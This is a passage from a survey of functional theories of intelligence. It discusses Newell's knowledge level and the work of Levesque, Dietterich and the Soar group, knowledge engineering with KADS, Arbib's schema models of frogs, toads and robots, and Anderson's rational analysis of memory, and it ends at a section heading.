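Newell had defined knowledge by its function without giving any mathematics. Hector Levesque's *Foundations of a Functional Approach to Knowledge Representation* (1984) gave a mathematical account that defines a knowledge base by what a user can tell it and ask it, without mentioning its data structures.

One can think of such a knowledge base as a set *e* of possible worlds, which are all the ways the world could be as far as it knows. Telling it a sentence removes the worlds in which the sentence is false, and it answers yes to a question if the sentence is true in every world that remains:

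TELL(*p*, *e*) = { *w* in *e* : *p* is true in *w* }

ASK(*p*, *e*) = yes, if *p* is true in every *w* in *e*

Suppose the only questions are whether the trains are running and whether the buses are running, which gives four possible worlds. Telling the knowledge base that at least one service is running rules out the world in which neither runs. It will not yet answer yes to "the trains are running" or to "the trains are not running", because the trains run in two of the remaining worlds but not in the third. Telling it that there are no buses leaves only one world, in which the trains run, so it answers yes to "the trains are running". Any two programs that give the same answers after the same messages have the same knowledge, however they are coded.

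Levesque then extended the language so that users could also refer to what the knowledge base knows, which McCarthy's program needs to report its own ignorance. The main technical result is that the knowledge base can still store everything in ordinary first-order logic. For example, a staff directory might know of exactly two managers, Ann and Bob. If a user tells it that everyone it does not know to be a manager is paid by the hour, it can store the sentence "everyone except Ann and Bob is paid by the hour". The order of messages matters, because if the directory later learns that Carol is a manager, it will still hold that she is paid by the hour.

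Levesque's definition makes a large part of Newell's idea exact, but it leaves out goals and actions and inherits the problem of logical closure. In full first-order logic, no program can correctly answer, in finite time, every question about what follows from a knowledge base. The definition therefore specifies what a knowledge base should do, and its builder has to decide how far the program will fall short of that.

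### Learning that adds no knowledge

Newell had not discussed learning. In *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, Thomas Dietterich (1986) tried to describe several learning programs in Newell's terms and found that they behaved quite differently.

LEX was a program that solved problems in integral calculus. It started with all the standard techniques and could in principle solve any solvable problem by trying them in every order. With practice it learned which technique suited which kind of expression. This made it much faster, but it did not enable LEX to solve any problem that it couldn't already have solved with enough time. At the knowledge level, therefore, LEX did not change. Dietterich called this kind of improvement symbol-level learning.

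MRS was a database that drew logical conclusions. If a user told it that all men are mortal, and later that Homer is a man, it could answer that Homer is mortal only after learning the second fact. The user supplied the new knowledge, and the principle of rationality predicts the new answer.

Programs that generalise from examples, such as AQ11, were hard to describe at the knowledge level. Dietterich imagined giving AQ11 three objects: a small red square that is pretty, a big black circle that is pretty, and a small black circle that is not. It might conclude that all big or red things are pretty. This does not follow from the examples, which fit "big or square" equally well. AQ11 chooses a rule by its form, preferring one that is as general as possible and has few alternatives joined by "or". A rule's form is a matter of the program's symbols, which a knowledge-level description leaves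 out.

One could keep the prediction by assuming that AQ11 had background knowledge, for instance that either everything big or red is pretty or everything big or black is. The third object rules out the second possibility, and the rule then follows. But AQ11 had also learned to diagnose 15 soybean diseases from 290 diseased plants, so the observer would have to assume that it had innate knowledge of soybeans, and new background knowledge for every later subject. Dietterich considered this absurd. He concluded that such programs gain knowledge in a way that the knowledge level cannot predict, and called this nondeductive knowledge-level learning. In a further chapter, *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, he derived the same three classes by asking whether the principle of rationality predicts a program's behaviour and whether the program's knowledge grows.

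Under this classification, a novice who has just heard the rules of chess already knows, by logical closure, how to play perfectly, so a grandmaster's years of study add no knowledge. Dietterich avoided this uncomfortable result by dividing the grandmaster into a part that knows the rules and a growing store of patterns for recognising good and bad positions. The store does gain knowledge, but whether someone has learned anything then depends on where the observer draws the boundary, which the knowledge level does not determine.

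Other researchers took up the scheme. Kocabas (1991), in *A Review of Learning*, classified learning by knowledge level, symbol level and device level.

### The reply from Soar

The classification posed a problem for Newell's own project, Soar, a cognitive architecture he developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of mental mechanisms in which researchers build models of many different tasks. Soar's long-term knowledge consists of rules that act when their conditions match the current situation. When the rules do not determine what to do next, Soar creates a subgoal and searches for an answer. It then creates a new rule, called a chunk, which gives the same answer directly next time. Chunking was Soar's only kind of learning, and it looks like symbol-level learning because a chunk stores only what Soar could already work out.

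In 1987 the Soar group showed that chunking could also produce new knowledge, using simple recognition and recall tasks. Suppose that Soar can build any string of letters and is shown one particular string. It sets a subgoal of building a copy, and uses the string it was shown only to choose among the possible steps. When Soar makes a chunk, it leaves out information that only ranked the options, because such information affects Soar's speed and not the correctness of its result. The new rule can therefore produce the string when it is no longer in view. This counts as new knowledge because, although Soar could already build the string, nothing it had stored implied that this was the one to recall.

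Rosenbloom and Aasman (1990) extended the method to generalising from several examples and presented this as a case of Dietterich's nondeductive learning. The work was complicated by Soar's inability to examine its own rules directly. These results do not refute Dietterich's definitions, but they show that the same mechanism can produce either kind of learning, so one cannot classify a system just by how it stores results.

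Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird (1989), in *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar*, also used the knowledge level to define intelligence. They held that a system is intelligent to the degree that it approximates a knowledge-level system, which uses all the knowledge it has. They treated generality, the range of goals and knowledge a system can handle, as a separate matter. By these definitions, a tic-tac-toe program that never loses is about as intelligent as possible, but not at all general. They found that Soar was good at handling knowledge of how to do things, but had significant doubts about how it handled knowledge of facts and of its own past, mainly because it learned only by chunking. Soar has since gained separate memories for facts and for past events, along with reinforcement learning, as Laird (2022) describes in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*.

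### Knowledge-level models of expert systems

Newell's idea had its largest practical influence among knowledge engineers, the people who interviewed experts and built programs from what they learned. William Clancey had tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students and found that they left out much of what a student needed. One rule for meningitis checked that the patient was over 17 before it considered whether the patient was an alcoholic. This order kept the program from asking doctors whether a child was an alcoholic, but the rule did not record that purpose. Newell had classed MYCIN as a contribution to knowledge with routine processing, but its rules mixed medical facts with decisions about the order of questions.

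In his 1985 paper *Heuristic Classification*, Clancey described what MYCIN did without reference to its rules. If a laboratory reports a white blood cell count below 2,500, the program treats the count as low, a low count as a sign of a weakened immune system, and such a patient as a "compromised host", someone unusually vulnerable to infection. It then uses an association based on experience, that compromised hosts often have infections from a large class called gram-negative bacteria. Finally it narrows the class to one member, such as *E. coli*. Clancey found the same pattern in programs on quite different subjects, including Grundy, which recommended novels by fitting readers to stereotypes. Each program abstracted the data, matched the result to a class of solutions and refined the solution.

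B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University proposed that expert problem-solving consists of a small number of "generic tasks", each with its own method and its own form of knowledge. One such task is hierarchical classification. For example, a diagnostic program first checks whether the patient has liver disease, and considers particular liver diseases only if the evidence supports that.

KADS, a European project in which the University of Amsterdam had a leading part, turned such ideas into a method for building systems. Its designers separated an expert's knowledge into layers and supplied reusable outlines for common tasks. A simplified model of the MYCIN example looks like this:

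| Layer | Contents |
|---|---|
| Domain | a count below 2,500 is low; compromised hosts often have gram-negative infections; *E. coli* is a gram-negative bacterium |
| Inference | abstract the data; match the abstraction to a class of diseases; refine the class |
| Task | abstract first, then match, then refine; if no refinement fits, try another class |

An engineer could keep the lower two rows and replace the top one to diagnose faults in a car. The engineer could also discuss the model with the doctor before anyone wrote a program.

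These models are not knowledge-level descriptions in Newell's sense, because the task layer mostly specifies the order of steps, which he assigned to the symbol level. The engineers needed that layer because logical closure does not capture a doctor's ability to ask sensible questions in a sensible order.

The layers could not be fully separated either. In *The Knowledge Level: The First Twenty Years*, Basden reports that van Heijst, Schreiber and Wielinga, from the Amsterdam tradition, concluded that one cannot ignore the interaction between knowledge of a subject and the strategy for using it. For example, an engineer who wants to classify diseases asks a doctor for different facts than an engineer who wants to simulate the course of an infection.

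### Much cited, seldom examined

By May 2001, the Web of Science had recorded 328 citations of Newell's paper, more than for any of his others. Basden found that most of the interest came more than a decade after publication. The largest group of citing papers concerned knowledge representation, modelling and ontologies, but researchers on human factors cited the paper as often as those in artificial intelligence. Most researchers whose work Basden sampled used the paper to justify discussing knowledge separately from its representation, then made no further use of the theory. Very few found radical incompleteness useful, and hardly any studied the theory itself.

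Newell looked back on his proposal in *Reflections on the Knowledge Level*, a short article published in 1993, after his death. According to Basden, who quotes from it, Newell still held his views on the existence of the knowledge level and the nature of knowledge, and expected acceptance to grow very gradually. He reported that researchers already working in logic felt little need for the idea, and complained that nobody had taken seriously his claim that the levels were real, or even found it intriguing. His colleague Daniel Bobrow recalled that Newell's main regret was that no one had worked out the idea in technical detail. That seems harsh on Levesque and Dietterich, although neither had produced a theory of how goals and knowledge together determine action.

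In *Exploring the Reality of the Knowledge Level*, Young and West later drew on pragmatism to defend Newell's claim that the knowledge level is real. Pragmatism is the philosophical view that the reality of a general concept is bound up with its practical effects. In their view, whether the knowledge level is real depends on the context, which is a weaker claim than Newell's.

Knowledge-level modelling split into separate lines of work. Its methods reached a mature form in CommonKADS, the successor to KADS, whose textbook came out around 2000, but libraries of reusable problem-solving methods never became standard tools. The domain layer was much more successful. During the 1990s it grew into research on ontologies, which are explicit definitions of the concepts and relations in a subject. They were intended to let programs with different data structures exchange facts. Thomas Gruber, who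 set out criteria for designing ontologies, explicitly based the idea on Newell's paper. He warned against "encoding bias", in which a symbol-level choice, such as a date format, becomes part of the definition of a concept. In 2004 the World Wide Web Consortium adopted OWL, a standard ontology language based on formal logic. Protégé, a Stanford program first built to collect knowledge from medical experts, became a widely used ontology editor.

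The rest of the programme lost ground to learning from examples. Interviewing experts was slow, and experts often could not explain what they did. As early as 1980, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared rules for diagnosing soybean diseases that the program AQ11 had learned with rules they got by questioning a plant pathologist. The learned rules were more accurate on new plants. As knowledge engineers turned to learning programs, they could no longer predict a system's conclusions from the knowledge they had put into it.

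## Arbib's schemas: describing function through action and checking it against neural circuits

Newell treats an agent's body only as a list of possible actions, and the knowledge level doesn't explain how the agent sees an object or moves a limb. Arbib started with seeing and moving, studying how frogs catch flies and how people pick up mugs. He wanted descriptions of these abilities that researchers could compare with real brains.

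Arbib wanted a position between two views of how much biology matters to understanding intelligence. Many AI researchers of the time liked to say that aeroplanes don't flap their wings, meaning that engineers can build intelligent machines without studying animals. Someone impressed by the effects of drugs on mood might instead insist that no account of the mind is complete without the chemistry of neurons. *Schemas vs. Symbols* (Arbib, 2021), which reuses parts of his 1993 review of a book by Newell, points out that aerodynamics explains the wings of both birds and aeroplanes with concepts such as lift. Arbib hoped that a vocabulary of "schemas" could do the same for brains and computers.

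### Units of perception and action

In Arbib's theory, a schema is a functional unit that combines some knowledge with a process for applying it. Newell had kept the two separate. A perceptual schema recognises something, such as a ball, and estimates the properties that matter for action, such as its size and speed. A motor schema is a control system for one kind of movement. *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)* (Arbib, 2025) traces the name to Piaget's work on how children's knowledge develops.

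Someone who sees two balls needs two working copies of the ball schema, one adjusted to each ball. Arbib called these copies schema instances. Each has an activity level. For a perceptual schema, this level represents confidence that the object is there, and for a motor schema it can represent readiness to act.

Either perception or a goal can activate a schema. The sight of a mug on a desk can activate the mug schema even in someone who wasn't looking for one. A thirsty person's goal of drinking can also activate it before any mug is in view, and the person then looks for one.

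Arbib wanted active schema instances to strengthen or inhibit one another, without a central program choosing among them. He called this process cooperative computation. In VISIONS, a system for interpreting photographs of outdoor scenes, a rounded patch might activate instances of both a "foliage" schema and an "ice cream" schema. These inhibit each other because the patch cannot be both. If the region below it activates a "tree trunk" schema, the trunk and foliage instances strengthen each other, and the ice cream instance loses activity.

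### Reaching for a mug

Everyday actions require several schemas to work in a definite order while exchanging information. Arbib called such a combination a coordinated control program. Barnden (1998), in *Michael A. Arbib, The Metaphorical Brain 2*, describes it as partly a flowchart and partly the kind of diagram that control engineers draw. Some of its connections activate a schema, and others carry a continuous stream of data. Arbib's 1981 handbook chapter gave a program for reaching that drew on Marc Jeannerod's studies of human hand movements. Applied to a mug, it works roughly as follows:

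1. The goal of picking up the mug activates a schema for visual search, and the person's eyes move until they find it.
2. Finding the mug activates perceptual schemas that estimate its size and orientation, along with its location.
3. The location guides the schema that moves the arm. Meanwhile the size determines how far another schema opens the hand, and the orientation determines how a third rotates it. The hand therefore takes on a suitable shape while the arm is still travelling.
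4. As the fast part of the arm movement ends, the hand begins to close during a slower final approach.
5. Contact with the mug activates a schema that tightens the grip, using touch instead of vision.

With practice, Arbib thought, such a combination can become a single unit that learning adjusts as a whole.

The motor schemas need not refer to particular muscles or fingers. Barnden reports Arbib's proposal that the brain plans a grasp with "virtual fingers", each of which can stand for one or more real fingers, or even the palm. The plan for lifting a mug might require one virtual finger through the handle, whether the handle has room for one real finger or three. Arbib used a similar idea to explain how people can write their names on a wall in recognisable handwriting with a paintbrush tied to a long pole, without ever having practised.

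The purpose of the reach also affects the grasp, since someone who wants to drink from a mug grips it differently from someone who wants to move it out of the way. *Rana computatrix to human language* (Arbib, 2003) describes a model of the monkey brain in which Andrew Fagg and Arbib included this effect. One pathway, through the parietal cortex, extracts how the hand could grip the object but has no information about what the object is. Another pathway identifies it as a mug, and the prefrontal cortex uses that identification and the current task to help select a grip.

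### Comparing functions with anatomy

One could draw the diagram for reaching without knowing anything about neurons. It becomes a theory of the brain only when someone proposes where each schema is located and how neurons there could carry it out. Arbib set out a method for doing this in *Levels of Modeling of Mechanisms of Visually Guided Behavior*, which *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published with commentaries in 1987. A researcher describes a behaviour as a set of interacting schemas, assigns them to brain regions, and predicts what an animal will do if one region is damaged. If the animal does something else, the researcher changes the assignment or divides the behaviour into schemas differently. Where anatomists know enough about a region's circuits, the researcher can also model them as a neural network and test whether it does what the schema requires.

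The division into schemas may need to change because one schema may involve several brain regions, and one region may contribute to many schemas. Arbib illustrated the problem with a small network that can perform either of two logical operations. One such network is a single unit that has three input lines and fires when at least two are active. When the third line is off, the unit fires only if both of the others are on (AND), and when the third line is on, either of the others is enough (OR). An observer who saw both behaviours might look for separate AND and OR parts, which the unit does not have.

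For this reason, Arbib did not want researchers to work only downwards from behaviour. Weitzenfeld, Arkin and colleagues state in *A Neural Schema Architecture for Autonomous Robots* that an analysis that starts from overall behaviour need not map onto one that starts from the neural circuitry. Arbib also did not want to wait until every circuit was known. He expected any model of his time to have detailed networks for some schemas, only a probable location in the brain for others, and no neural data for the rest.

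### The frog that computes

Arbib tried the method on frogs and toads, which have simpler brains than monkeys and a small set of visually guided behaviours. From the 1970s he and his students built a family of models that he named *Rana computatrix*, "the frog that computes". The name echoes *Machina speculatrix*, a wheeled robot "tortoise" that the neurophysiologist Grey Walter had built to seek light and avoid obstacles.

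The series began with the choice between two flies. David Ingle found in 1968 that a frog with two fly-like objects in range may snap at one of them, snap at neither, or snap at the empty space between them. Richard Didday modelled the choice with a layer of neurons that corresponds to positions in the visual field. Each neuron receives excitation from its own position while activity elsewhere inhibits it. A version with only two neurons, whose activities are *x*₁ and *x*₂ and whose inputs from the flies are *s*₁ and *s*₂, shows how this works:

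d*x*₁/d*t* = −*x*₁ + max(0, *s*₁ − 2*x*₂)

d*x*₂/d*t* = −*x*₂ + max(0, *s*₂ − 2*x*₁)

If both neurons start at zero and the inputs are 10 and 8, the activities settle at 10 and 0, so the neuron for the more vigorous fly completely suppresses the other. If both inputs are 9, the activities settle at 3 each until a small disturbance breaks the tie. A frog that snaps only when activity is high would do nothing until then. Engineers now call such a circuit "winner-takes-all". It accounts for two of Ingle's three results, but not for the snap at empty space.

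The next model added predators. Roughly speaking, a toad treats small moving objects as food and large ones as enemies. Arbib first considers the simplest design, in which one perceptual schema detects small moving objects and triggers approach, and another detects large ones and triggers avoidance. Visual signals from a toad's eyes reach both the tectum, a region of the midbrain, and the pretectum, just in front of it. If the small-object schema is in the tectum and the large-object schema is in the pretectum, a toad without a pretectum should approach small objects as usual and ignore large ones.

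Jörg-Peter Ewert found that toads with lesions of the pretectum approached large moving objects too, so the schemas had to change. In the revised model, the tectum contains a schema for *all* moving objects, which triggers approach. The pretectum still contains the schema for large moving objects, but this schema now inhibits approach as well as triggering avoidance. Without the pretectum, nothing inhibits approach, so the toad approaches even its predators.

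| Object | Intact toad | Simple model, no pretectum | Revised model, no pretectum | Ewert's toads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and moving | approaches | approaches | approaches | approached |
| Large and moving | avoids | does nothing | approaches | approached |

In the revised model, no region recognises prey. Intact toads distinguish small objects from large ones only because two regions interact, which nobody could have inferred from watching the toads. Arbib's account simplifies the history, since Ewert and Werner von Seelen had already published a model of the interaction in 1974. The revised model also fits the results partly because Arbib chose it to fit them. But the episode shows that lesions can count against a division into schemas before anyone knows the circuits inside either region.

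To snap accurately, a frog also has to judge distance. It has two cues, the focusing of each eye's lens and the disparity between the two eyes' views. Disparity is ambiguous when there are several targets. If each eye sees two worms, there are four ways to pair an image in one eye with an image in the other, and two of the pairings correspond to worms that do not exist. Donald House's model, from the early 1980s, has one map of possible positions for each cue. Positions within a map compete much as the two flies do, while matching positions in the two maps excite each other. The false worms' positions get no support from the focusing map, so activity there dies away.

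With distances available, the models could include barriers. A frog that sees a worm through a fence often goes round the fence instead of lunging at the worm. In an early version by the student S. Epstein, the worm produces a peak of excitation that fades with angle, and the fence produces a trough slightly wider than the fence. Suppose the excitation is 100 in the worm's direction and halves every 20 degrees, while the trough subtracts 100. If the fence extends from 40 degrees left of the worm to 10 degrees right, the total is zero in the worm's direction, about 25 just past the left end and about 70 just past the right end, so the frog heads for the right end.

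Epstein's version covers only the direction in which the frog sets off. Arbib and House added separate depth maps for prey and barriers, because a frog can snap at a worm that is within a tongue's length behind the fence. In one of their models, every position on the map has an arrow showing which way the frog should move from there. Prey contribute arrows pointing towards them, and fence posts contribute mostly sideways arrows.

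Each addition keeps most of the earlier model and modifies its effect, as when the large-object schema inhibits approach. Arbib suggested that brains might have evolved in a similar way, but he did not claim that evolution followed his sequence or that the frog's brainstem carries out the algorithm with arrows. The lesion evidence therefore supports the division between approach and avoidance much better than it supports the account of detours.

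### Schemas in robots

Ronald Arkin applied the detour model to robotics. In his method, each active motor schema produces a vector, and the robot adds the vectors and moves in the direction of the sum. Suppose the schema for reaching a goal produces a vector of 4 units straight ahead, and the schema for avoiding an obstacle produces 1 unit backwards and 2 units to the right. The sum is 3 units ahead and 2 to the right, so the robot veers past the obstacle without planning a route. Weitzenfeld and colleagues report that robots of many sizes have used the method, from small competition machines to military vehicles.

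When schema outputs are added as vectors, two equal attractions on either side move the robot towards the empty space between them, an error Ingle's frogs also make. An obstacle that repels the robot exactly as strongly as the goal attracts it will stop the robot. Designers therefore need a rule for when schemas should blend their outputs and when one should suppress another.

Weitzenfeld and colleagues connected neural versions of the toad's perceptual schemas to Arkin's motor schemas in a simulated robot. The task came from experiments in which a toad sat 20 centimetres from a fence, with prey 10 centimetres beyond it. The toad went straight to one end of a fence 10 centimetres wide. With a fence 20 centimetres wide, it went to the nearest gap between the posts, bumped into them, backed up and tried again until it could see the end of the fence. In the model, each bump strengthens the inhibition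 from the fence, which gradually makes the gaps less attractive than the way round. The simulated robot followed the same kind of path. Its motor schemas were not implemented as neural networks, so the simulation tested perception and choice more than movement.

Other roboticists arrived at similar designs independently. Rodney Brooks's subsumption architecture of 1986 controls a robot with layers of simple modules that run at the same time, and Arbib regarded it as a version of schemas. Neither approach requires a single central model of the world between the robot's sensors and its motors.

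A separate line of work took its schemas directly from Piaget, mostly through Gary Drescher, whose programs learned what result each action has in each context. Lagriffoul (2022), in *A Schema-Based Robot Controller Complying With the Constraints of Biological Systems*, criticises these systems for finishing perception before choosing an action, and finishing the action before looking again. Most of them also combine all the senses into a single description of the world. Lagriffoul set out to control a simulated robot with about 100 learned schemas that process each sense separately and can change an action midway. This brings the Piagetian work close to Arbib's starting point.

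### One schema, several instances

Arbib's theory relies on schema instances, but it does not explain how neurons could produce them. In a commentary on the 1987 article, Barnden considers a schema made up of one specific network of neurons. If only one instance can exist at a time, the network's current activity can represent it. Two simultaneous instances need different values, but a neuron cannot fire at two rates at once. The brain might copy the network, superimpose the two states somehow, or store each instance's values elsewhere. Each option raises further problems, such as how the brain recruits spare neurons quickly enough and releases them afterwards.

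Arbib admitted in his 1989 book, *The Metaphorical Brain 2*, that he had no account of this. Barnden's review adds that at a later workshop Arbib suggested that instances might often be just stored settings, which a single active schema uses one at a time. That would avoid the problem of copies, but it would also give up the idea of many instances working at once, which was the basis of cooperative computation in VISIONS. The toad models are unaffected either way, because each of their schemas has only one permanent instance.

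Barnden also doubted that VISIONS could scale up. A patch that might be foliage or ice cream might also be a cloud, mashed potato or a hairdo, and a system with a person's range of knowledge would have to resolve competition among a huge number of schema instances. He questioned the boundaries between schemas too, because Arbib had proposed separate perceptual schemas for a barrier in front of the prey, a chasm in front of it and a clear path, without arguing that they were separate. One schema might produce all three behaviours, just as one unit can perform both AND and OR. Arbib's method allows for such a correction, but only if somebody does the relevant experiment.

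### Whether the middle level is needed

*Neural Organization* (1998), by Arbib, Péter Érdi and János Szentágothai, tried to cover together the brain's structure, function and dynamics (how activity changes over time, usually described with differential equations). Keil and Davids (2000), in *Lifting the screen on Neural organization*, argued that the functional level between structure and dynamics is unnecessary. They thought that treating schemas as computer programs and relying on terms such as "coding" and "representation" kept the brain a black box.

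Ewert's work on toads is a good defence of schemas, because the schema level produced a prediction that an experiment could refute while the circuits were still unknown. Arbib also argues that a model soon becomes unintelligible as it gains neural detail, unless a coarser description accompanies it.

Neuroscientists can now test whether they need the coarser description. Arbib (2025) discusses a simulation of the adult fruit fly's central brain, built from a wiring diagram of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. It accurately reproduces the activation of taste neurons and of a small circuit for grooming the antennae, although nobody divided the brain into schemas beforehand. This is evidence for Keil and Davids's view that prediction does not require a functional level. Arbib doubts that copying a brain in such detail amounts to understanding it. The simulation's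 successes are also hard to describe without words such as "taste" and "grooming", which name functions.

### What a toad's schemas are for

In *Brahe, looking for Kepler*, a review of *Neural Organization*, Edelman makes the opposite complaint, that schemas explain too little about function. He distinguishes how a part of the brain operates from what function it serves, and argues that schemas address only the operation. He compares explaining a system by its schemas to explaining how a program fulfils its function by saying that it uses subroutines. Knowing that the airline reservation system SABRE has many subroutines would not tell anyone that it sells seats.

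Edelman is right about the general theory, which can describe any behaviour, useful or not, as interacting schemas. In the revised model of the toad, the schema for large objects inhibits approach. If approach inhibited avoidance instead, the schema diagram would be equally good, although a heron would soon eat a toad that behaved this way. The reason to prefer the first diagram has to come from outside the theory, namely that a toad can survive missing a fly but not failing to avoid a heron.

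Individual models do contain claims about purpose, because Arbib defined schemas by the tasks an animal performs in a physical environment. But he took those tasks from biologists who had studied the animals. The schema for small moving objects explains why a frog will snap at a wiggled pencil tip and starve among dead flies. It does not explain why such a crude rule is good enough. The rule works because small moving things in a frog's environment are usually edible.

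Barnden proposed that a schema could be specified by a mathematical relation between its inputs and outputs, leaving open what program or network computes it. This addition would have brought schemas closer to the "what" in Marr's computational level, but it would still have omitted the "why". Arbib's general answer to the "why" is that intelligence serves survival and reproduction in a complex environment. Frogs and herons both survive with very different schemas, so this goal alone does not determine which schemas an animal should have.

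## Anderson's rational analysis: predicting behaviour from the environment

Arbib's schemas do not explain why a frog's crude rule for recognising food is good enough, because that depends on the frog's environment. John Anderson, of Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to explain behaviour mainly through the environment. He proposed that psychologists describe the environment mathematically, work out how an ideally adapted mind would behave in it, and predict that people behave the same way.

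Anderson had by then spent 15 years developing cognitive architectures. In *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis*, Anderson (1988) credited his change of direction to Marr's advice that an algorithm is easier to understand by studying the problem it solves than the machinery that runs it. Marr had followed this advice for vision, but a few years earlier Anderson had not seen how it could apply to memory or reasoning, where the problem is much less obvious.

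### The principle and the method

Anderson's principle of rationality is that the cognitive system always operates to optimise how well the organism's behaviour is adapted. Newell's principle has the same name but is weaker, because it has no notion of a best action. Anderson assumes the organism does whatever is best, so a theorist who can define "best" can usually make a definite prediction.

Anderson declined to justify the principle by natural selection, because in many cases evolution does not optimise. He treated it as an empirical hypothesis, which psychologists should judge by how well the theories that use it predict behaviour. Chater and Oaksford (1999), in *Ten years of the rational analysis of cognition*, point out that the adaptation could come from evolution or from learning during a person's life. If it comes from learning, people's memory should change when their surroundings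 do. Cao, Afrasiabi and Austerweil, in *How does modern life affect memory retrieval*, propose that as technology speeds up the pace of life, the brain should come to expect items at a faster rate. They studied this using news headlines.

Anderson's method, rational analysis, has six steps:

1. Specify exactly what the goals of the cognitive system are.
2. Build a formal model of the environment to which the system has adapted.
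3. Make as few assumptions as possible about the costs of computation.
4. Derive the behaviour that is optimal given the goals, the environment and the costs.
5. Compare this behaviour with the results of experiments.
6. If the predictions are wrong, revise the theory and repeat.

The theory consists of assumptions about goals, the environment and computational limits, from which researchers derive predictions to test. Most of these assumptions concern the world outside the head, so researchers can in principle check them directly, which is much harder to do with a hidden mechanism. The relevant environment is everyday life, which Anderson expected to be less structured than a laboratory. Someone who forgets a list of words before an experimenter asks for it may therefore be following a policy that works well outside the laboratory.

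### What memory is for

Anderson applied rational analysis to human memory, although memory seems a poor candidate because people regard it as slow and unreliable compared with a computer's. He thought a library's search system was a fairer comparison. Such a system holds files, indexes them by terms such as keywords, and receives queries made up of such terms. In human memory, the files are memories and the queries are cues from the situation. If someone says "Think of a home run at Three Rivers Stadium", a baseball fan might remember seeing Willie Stargell hit one there.

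A query like this does not determine which memory the speaker has in mind. The best any system can do is estimate, for each memory, the probability that it is the one needed now. Anderson called this the memory's need probability. The goal is to find the needed memories without spending much effort on others.

Failing to retrieve a needed memory has a cost, *C*ₘ, and checking a memory that turns out to be irrelevant has a usually much smaller cost, *C*ᵤ. The second of these is the only computational cost in the analysis. The optimal policy is to consider memories in descending order of need probability *p*, and to stop when the expected cost of skipping the next one is less than the expected cost of checking it:

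*p* × *C*ₘ < (1 − *p*) × *C*ᵤ

Suppose that missing a needed memory has a cost *C*ₘ of 19 and checking an unneeded one has a cost *C*ᵤ of 1. For a memory with a need probability of 0.10, the expected cost is 1.9 for skipping and 0.9 for checking, so the system should check it. At 0.03 the costs are 0.57 and 0.97, so it should stop. The two costs are equal at 0.05, which is the threshold below which the system stops. In general the threshold is *C*ᵤ / (*C*ₘ + *C*ᵤ), so raising the cost of a miss from 19 to 99 lowers it to 0.01, and the system searches further.

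With a threshold of 0.05, a person never retrieves a memory that has a 4% chance of being useful. In one such case in 25, the memory would have been useful, and the person will experience this as a failure of memory, although the policy is the best one available.

### From probabilities to recall and speed

The stopping rule seems to imply that people recall every memory above the threshold and none below it. Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, avoided this by assuming that estimates of need probability contain random error, so the chance of recall rises smoothly as need probability increases. They worked with odds, the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't, so a probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.25. With a suitable distribution of errors, the odds of recalling an item are a power function of its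 need odds, which means that multiplying the need odds by a fixed factor always multiplies the recall odds by a fixed factor too.

They also derived a prediction about retrieval speed. If the system considers memories in order of need odds, the time to reach one depends on how many others have higher odds. Most memories probably have odds near zero and a few have high odds, much as most words are rare and a few are very common. For a typical distribution of this shape, doubling a memory's need odds halves the time to reach it.

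Anderson and Schooler noted that their analysis does not depend on whether the mind checks memories one at a time, as the description so far suggests, or processes many at once. They preferred the second view, in which different memories receive different shares of processing.

### History and context

To apply the stopping rule, a system needs some way of estimating need probability. Anderson proposed that memory uses two kinds of evidence, namely the item's history of past use, *H*, and the cues in the present situation, *Q*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines them:

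*P*(*A*|*H*,*Q*) / *P*(not *A*|*H*,*Q*) = [*P*(*A*|*H*) / *P*(not *A*|*H*)] × the product, over every cue *i* in *Q*, of [*P*(*i*|*A*) / *P*(*i*|not *A*)]

*A* means that the memory is needed. The left side is its need odds, and the first term on the right is the history factor, the odds given past use alone. The rest is the context factor, which compares how likely each cue is to be present when the memory is needed and when it isn't.

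Suppose a woman rarely needs to remember where she keeps the birthday candles. The memory's history gives odds of 1 to 99 that she needs it now, a probability of 0.01, which is well below the threshold of 0.05. She then sees a cake, and a cake is 20 times as likely to be in view when she needs that memory as when she doesn't. The odds become 20 to 99, a probability of about 0.17, so she remembers where the candles are.

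Multiplying the cues' contributions assumes that the cues are independent. Anderson used this assumption as an approximation to see roughly what a rational system would do. He did not claim that it is true, or that the mind works as if it were.

### Library books and forgotten facts

The history factor requires knowing how past use predicts future use. Anderson thought it nearly impossible to follow people around and record every fact they used, but libraries record every loan. Burrell (1980), in *A Simple Stochastic Model for Library Loans*, had modelled such records from Sussex, Cambridge and Pittsburgh, partly to help librarians predict the effects of moving little-used books out of the main collection. The version that Anderson borrowed makes three assumptions:

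- Books differ in desirability, meaning how often people borrow them on average. The rates follow a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that has two parameters, *v* and *b*.
- A book's rate of borrowing declines with age.
- Loans occur at random moments, at whatever the book's current rate is.

Nobody can observe desirability directly, so the best estimate of a book's rate has to come from its record. Leaving out the decline with age for the moment, the estimate for a book that arrived *t* days ago and has had *n* loans is

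(*v* + *n*) / (*b* + *t*)

If *v* is 1 and *b* is 100, a new book has an estimated rate of 0.01 loans a day. After 100 days the estimate is 0.005 for a book that nobody has borrowed, 0.010 for a book with one loan, and 0.050 for a book with nine. Each extra loan adds 0.005. If facts in memory behave like books, this would explain the effect of practice, since a fact that someone has used often is more likely to be needed and so comes to mind faster.

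The formula also produces forgetting. A book that people borrowed four times in its first 100 days has an estimated rate of 0.025 on day 100. If nobody borrows it again, the estimate falls to 0.010 by day 400 and to 0.005 by day 900. The estimate falls even though the book has not changed, because each idle day makes it more likely that the early loans were luck. Putting back the decline with age makes the estimate fall faster, and Anderson reported that the full model predicts people's forgetting quite accurately.

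The model in this form fails to predict a third effect, which involves the timing of study. In a 1976 experiment by Arthur Glenberg, people studied each item twice. They did better on a test soon after the second study if the two studies had been close together, and better on a much later test if the studies had been far apart. Burrell's formula uses the number of loans and the book's age but not the dates of the loans, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

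Anderson and R. Milson published a fuller model in 1989, in which an item's desirability can rise as well as fall and items differ in how volatile they are. An item with several uses close together a long time ago was probably a passing interest, so its need probability is now low. If the same number of uses came at wide intervals, the item is probably still in demand. This revision is what Anderson meant by repeating the process when predictions fail.

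### The lawyer in the park
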